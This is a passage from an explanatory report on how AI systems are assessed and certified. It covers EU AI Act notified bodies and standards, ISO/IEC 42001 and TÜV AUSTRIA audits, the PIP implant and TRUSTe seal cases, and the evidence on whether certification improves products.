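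Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the maker's quality management system and technical file. It can get access to the training and test data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can examine the model itself. The amended Article 43(3) also applies these powers to products such as medical devices, and adds checks on the maker's quality management.

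A body that is qualified to assess pacemakers may have little expertise in neural networks. The new Annex XIV therefore lists codes for types of product and types of technology, such as systems that process images, generative AI and agents. Each body's authorisation will specify which codes it covers. Bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess the AI in them if their existing authorisation included checks on matters such as their expertise. They must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

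### Standards, and the missing numbers

Neither the Act nor its annexes give a figure for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU usually puts general requirements in the law and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the company, but they have to show what is wrong.

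The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. They have finished one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which was adopted on 12 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption of conformity began only on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The other standards were still in development that month.

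CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. A company that follows EN 18286 can claim a presumption of conformity with the Act for its quality management, but not for its data or its system's accuracy.

Without the other standards, makers have to choose their own measures. In this invented example, the company tests its tool on 1,000 applicants whom a panel of experts has already judged:

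| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 100 | 150 |
| Recommended by the tool | 100 | 150 |
| Qualified and recommended | 80 | 120 |

The tool finds 80% of the qualified people among both women and men, and 80% of its recommendations are right in each group. By those measures it treats women and men equally, but it recommends 20% of the women and 30% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.67. One company could sign the declaration based on the first two figures, while another with the same results might decide it had to fix the tool. Either could also ask whether finding 80% of qualified people is enough.

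A finished standard may not settle this, because a standard for every sector can hardly set one accuracy figure for both CV screening and exam marking. It will probably tell companies how to choose and justify a measure instead. That would still help, because an authority could check whether a company had followed the steps.

A maker of facial recognition software must use a notified body until suitable standards exist. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, the manufacturer must now follow standards or equivalent Commission specifications that cover all the requirements in the table above, and none exist yet. The CV company may assess its own tool whether or not standards exist, so for now it can do so without a harmonised standard or an outside assessor.

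The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards come too late. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports a request to the Commission for more openness from the organisations that draft the standards. If a standard ends up setting how much bias a hiring tool may have, job applicants have an interest in who wrote it.

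### The new dates, and the systems they leave out

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, where makers can test systems under an authority's supervision |
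| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, including CV tools |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

Article 111(2) exempts systems first sold before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without an assessment. Employers may therefore find both assessed and unassessed tools on sale. The exemption also gives makers a reason to rush products out before the deadline, and perhaps to delay improvements afterwards. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change.

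### What evidence there is

Because these duties don't apply yet, nobody can know whether tools that go through the procedure make fewer errors or treat groups more equally. Most of the published figures concern cost. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a much higher estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The two estimates may not count the same things.

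Both leave out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which is the largest expense for some small companies. A 2021 study for the Commission put this cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing. A start-up that sells only a CV tool can't spread the cost across many products, as a company with 50 products can.

In 2025 Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in which their makers worked through the requirements with officials, and the government then published practical guides. Pilots like this can help show which requirements confuse people. Learning whether the assessment catches faults would require independent retesting of the systems afterwards, preferably alongside some that had not been assessed.

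### The record of notified bodies

The best evidence on outside assessment in Europe comes from medical devices, and some of it is unfavorable. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality management system. For years PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

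TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It had not examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. A German patient sued, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine such records, though they had to act on any sign that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, but French courts later found it negligent.

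An assessor who relies on the maker's documents can miss honest mistakes as well as fraud like PIP's. If the test set for a CV-screening tool overlaps with its training data, the documents will show an excellent score, and only someone who examines the data or tests the tool on new applicants will discover the problem. Annex VII allows the notified body to do both but doesn't require it to run its own tests every time, so much will depend on how often these bodies choose to.

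In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the system more directly by inventing a hip implant with dangerous design faults and presenting it to notified bodies, at least one of which was prepared to approve it. The sting shows that the failure at PIP did not depend on a uniquely cunning manufacturer, though a single case can't establish how often notified bodies accepted dangerous devices.

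The EU responded with surprise inspections, joint reviews of the notified bodies and, from 2021, a stricter law on medical devices. The reform may have improved the assessments, but it certainly slowed them. Fewer bodies qualified, and makers often waited more than a year for a certificate. In 2023 the EU had to extend the deadlines for older devices, some until the end of 2028, partly because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices.

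### Should makers assess themselves?

In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities argued that an outside body should generally assess high-risk AI before sale. A company that assesses its own system has money at stake in the result and may miss its own errors. The FDA had to question even experienced makers of radiology software about their tests, and under internal control no outside reviewer will do that before the sale.

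Supporters of self-assessment reply that there are too few competent assessors. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justify limiting outside assessment, at least at first, on the grounds that existing certifiers have experience mainly in product safety. Requiring outside assessment could also create long queues. If ten notified bodies could each assess 20 hiring tools a year, they would need five years to clear a backlog of 1,000, and every substantial update would add to it. Some makers would put off useful corrections to avoid the queue.

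Companies that assess their own systems can still be fined for breaking the high-risk rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for smaller companies, it is whichever is lower. But New York's weak enforcement suggests that large fines deter little if nobody looks for violations.

Outside assessment also involves a conflict of interest, because the maker chooses and pays the notified body. A strict body may lose customers to a lenient one. The PIP case and the fake hip are reasons to doubt that having a notified body approve the maker's documents adds much by itself. There is a stronger case for having outsiders test the product on cases the maker has never seen, as FIND did with tuberculosis software. For hiring tools, authorities could test a random sample of products after sale. This would avoid the queue for assessment before sale, but some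 applicants would be screened by a faulty tool before the fault was found.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can require notified bodies to assess CV-screening tools and other Annex III systems without a new law. It has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. Counting the available bodies is easy, but judging how well internal control works will require somebody to collect makers' files and retest their tools, because companies keep the files to themselves unless an authority asks for them.

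## Voluntary certification

A company can pay for a certificate that no law requires, perhaps because hospitals ask for one before they buy. Some certificates cover how an organisation manages its AI work, and others cover the measured performance of one system. A buyer who mistakes the first kind for the second may believe that a product is accurate when no outsider has tested it.

### Certifying how an organisation works

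ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The company assesses the risks of its AI, chooses controls for them, and lists the controls in a document called the statement of applicability.

The companies that issue these certificates must meet standards too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems, and ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as adding requirements for those that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces requirements from both in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

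The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's policies and risk assessments and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the company follows its own procedures by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading a sample of records. Before it gets the certificate, the company has to correct any major fault and present a plan for correcting minor ones. The auditors can't make the final decision on certification.

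Suppose the tuberculosis company's procedures require it to test every update on 200 sick people and release the update only if it detects the disease in at least 80% of them. The company has released 40 updates, and the auditors pick five and ask for the test records. If the company skipped the test for four of the 40, the auditors have only a 43% chance of picking at least one of those four. They have to warn in their report that they worked from a sample.

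If the records are in order, the company passes this part of the audit. The auditors may ask how the company arrived at 80%, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy, and the rules don't require anyone to run the model on an X-ray. The company can withhold source code and raw data as confidential if the certifier decides it can do an adequate audit without them.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a smaller check at least once a calendar year and do a broader audit before the certificate expires. Between audits, the company must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner, new key staff or a major change in procedures. The examples in the rules don't include a new version of a model, so a company could probably replace every model it sells and keep its certificate. A certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously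 or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the yearly audits. If the company doesn't fix the problem in the time allowed, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

Every ISO 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so a company that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified X-ray reader" is misusing the certificate. Like the ISO 13485 certificate described earlier, it is evidence about the company's procedures, not about how many patients have disease that the software misses.

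In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on how hospitals should choose and monitor AI tools. They planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. This would cover a hospital's procedures, so two certified hospitals could use tools of very different accuracy.

### Certifying one system

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, sells a certificate for individual AI applications. Its assessors read the documents and interview the developers, then inspect the model and its protection against manipulation. They return every year, and the certificate holder has to apply again after three years. The scheme covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, so it could cover an X-ray reader but not a chatbot. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically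 valid testing* (2023), a paper from the team behind the scheme, called it the only commercial certificate at the time that covered the quality of the finished product as well as the development process.

The audit catalogue, which TÜV AUSTRIA developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz and others, has three core requirements. The first is that the company define the application domain by describing the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a procedure that an outsider could repeat to draw test cases.

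How testers choose the test cases affects what a score means. For example, a system might detect scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If the testers draw parts at random, a system that classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores about 80%. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system is right on at least 60% of the red parts.

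Next, the company sets minimum performance requirements, based on the system's purpose, the law and an assessment of what errors would cost. These can include a limit on unequal treatment of groups. The last step is a statistical test on independently drawn cases. The company has to show that the system exceeds the minimum by more than luck would explain, usually at the 5% level. With a minimum accuracy of 90%, the same observed score can pass or fail:

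| Test cases | Correct | Chance that a model with 90% accuracy would do this well | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 (94%) | 11.7% | Fails |
| 200 | 188 (94%) | 3.2% | Passes |

A small test therefore hurts a company's chances, but it would help the company get the "certificate of fairness" described earlier.

The auditors have published a list of typical mistakes they found in companies' work. Some developers had trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries but meant to sell it across Europe. Others had put images from one video in both the training and the test data, or had used filters to imitate difficult conditions instead of collecting real images of them. Some test sets were too small to support any firm conclusion. Some developers found a systematic weakness when they tested unusual cases, but ignored it because the overall score looked good enough.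 The list shows that auditors who examine the data can find faults that directly affect accuracy, but it has no counts, so it can't show how common these mistakes are or how many the companies corrected.

The statistical test behind this kind of certificate applies only to the version tested, so it doesn't cover an updated version. Repeating the test after each update isn't enough, because each attempt is another chance for an inadequate version to pass by luck.

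The scheme's designers suggest dividing the 5% among the versions in advance. With five planned versions, each might get 1%. If a version passes, its share is added to that of the next version, which is then tested at 2%, but if it fails, its share is lost. This keeps the chance of ever approving an inadequate version below 5%, although a good version faces a stricter test if it follows a failure. The designers think certifying updates still needs a lot of research.

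Some schemes are stricter about changes. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes one from Malta's technology regulator, which requires renewal every two years and a new audit after every material change. The auditors mainly review the code to check that the system matches the developer's description.

Certificates for individual systems can also leave out fairness. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme they built with the Swiss certifier CertX. Its 139 objectives covered subjects such as reliability and human oversight, but the team left fairness for a later version. The applicant first assesses how risky its own system is, and the certifier then checks that assessment.

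Outsiders may be unable to judge whether a scheme's criteria are strict enough. TÜV AUSTRIA has published a summary of its catalogue, but *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the full 2021 version was not public. A buyer can still ask the certified company for its minimum performance figures and the size of its test.

### Accreditation, and who pays whom

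Accreditation is a check on the certifier. In the UK, UKAS accredits certifiers, and its staff observe some of their audits to see how the auditors work. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and 12 more were in the process. One of the seven, BSI (2026), announced in March that it had accreditation from the American, British and Dutch bodies.

Certifiers can generally sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer needs to check that the certifier is accredited for the right standard. A body accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI. Accreditation also doesn't make a certificate more relevant. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't depend on a performance test, while TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate does, even though its scheme was not accredited as of 2025.

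ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. An auditor with only one year of AI experience can recognise a missing test report but may not notice that information has leaked from the test data into training. The team as a whole must have the skills the audit requires.

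As with notified bodies, the company that wants the certificate chooses the certifier and pays for the audits. The certifier pays the accreditation body. The rules are meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits. NABCB also lists a requirement that certifiers examine their income to show that commercial pressure does not affect their decisions.

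### Why weak applicants may want a lenient seal most

Suppose a seal costs €10,000. It would bring €5,000 in extra sales to a company that buyers already trust, and €50,000 to a company with a poor product by reassuring buyers. If the certifier approves nearly everyone, only the second company has a reason to apply, which economists call adverse selection. If the poor product would need €100,000 of repairs to pass, that company stays away too, or at least has to improve the product before it can profit from the seal.

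Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this idea on seals that websites displayed to show that they were trustworthy. A seal is informative only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site),

which means that trustworthy sites have to hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman took about half a million popular websites and rated them with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It signed up with a new email address at each one to count the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs on offer to look for spyware.

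| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the condition failed. The result held when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

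TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years and had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Three of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy, but the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 3.0%, so the difference from other sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

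In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings and said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. This is compatible with Edelman's figures, because the process may have improved the sites that went through it and still left them worse than average.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman argues that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

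Later events supported his doubts about TRUSTe's checks. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, approved a settlement of its complaint that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers have to do much more than TRUSTe did, so AI certification may not have the same result. The risk is greatest where certifiers compete on price and nobody tests the certified products afterwards.

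### Whether certification improves anything

Research on other management standards is more encouraging. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted it were more likely to survive than similar ones that did not, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

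Matching certified companies with similar uncertified ones makes the comparison fairer, but it can't remove every difference between the groups. A company may seek a certificate because it has ambitious managers or expects a large new customer, and either could explain its later growth. Sales are also a poor guide to whether a product works.

Suppose certified AI products miss 10% of cases and uncertified ones miss 15%. If the certified products already missed only 10% before their makers applied, certification helps buyers choose but did not improve the products. If they used to miss 15%, certification is a plausible cause of the improvement. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing the same companies' products on fresh cases before and after certification, alongside products whose makers never applied.

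Neither Edelman's study nor Levine and Toffel's measured AI systems, so they don't establish whether certified AI is more accurate or treats groups more equally. Research on AI audits is still largely about how to design them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. About two-thirds proposed or discussed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

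### How to read a certificate

| What to check | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certificate for one system |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which parts of the organisation and which activities it covers | Whether it covers the model alone or the whole product, including safeguards |
| Version | The version of the statement of applicability | The exact software version, compared with the one on sale |
| Criteria | Which controls the company chose and which it left out | The measures and minimum values, including any for separate groups |
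| Test data | Normally none, because auditors sample records | Who drew the cases, from which population, how many, and whether the developers had seen them |
| Assessor's independence | Who accredited the certifier, and for which standard | The same, and whether the assessor ran the tests or read the maker's results |
| Expiry | The end date, and whether the yearly audits took place | The end date, and which changes end the certificate early |

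It is particularly important to specify what is being certified when a product depends on another company's model. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% examine the full system. If a hospital's software sends letters to a certified model but cuts off the last page of each one, the model's certificate won't reveal the fault.

Under the rules for certifying management systems, a certifier can't share the audit report without the audited company's consent, so a buyer who wants to see the auditors' findings has to ask that company.
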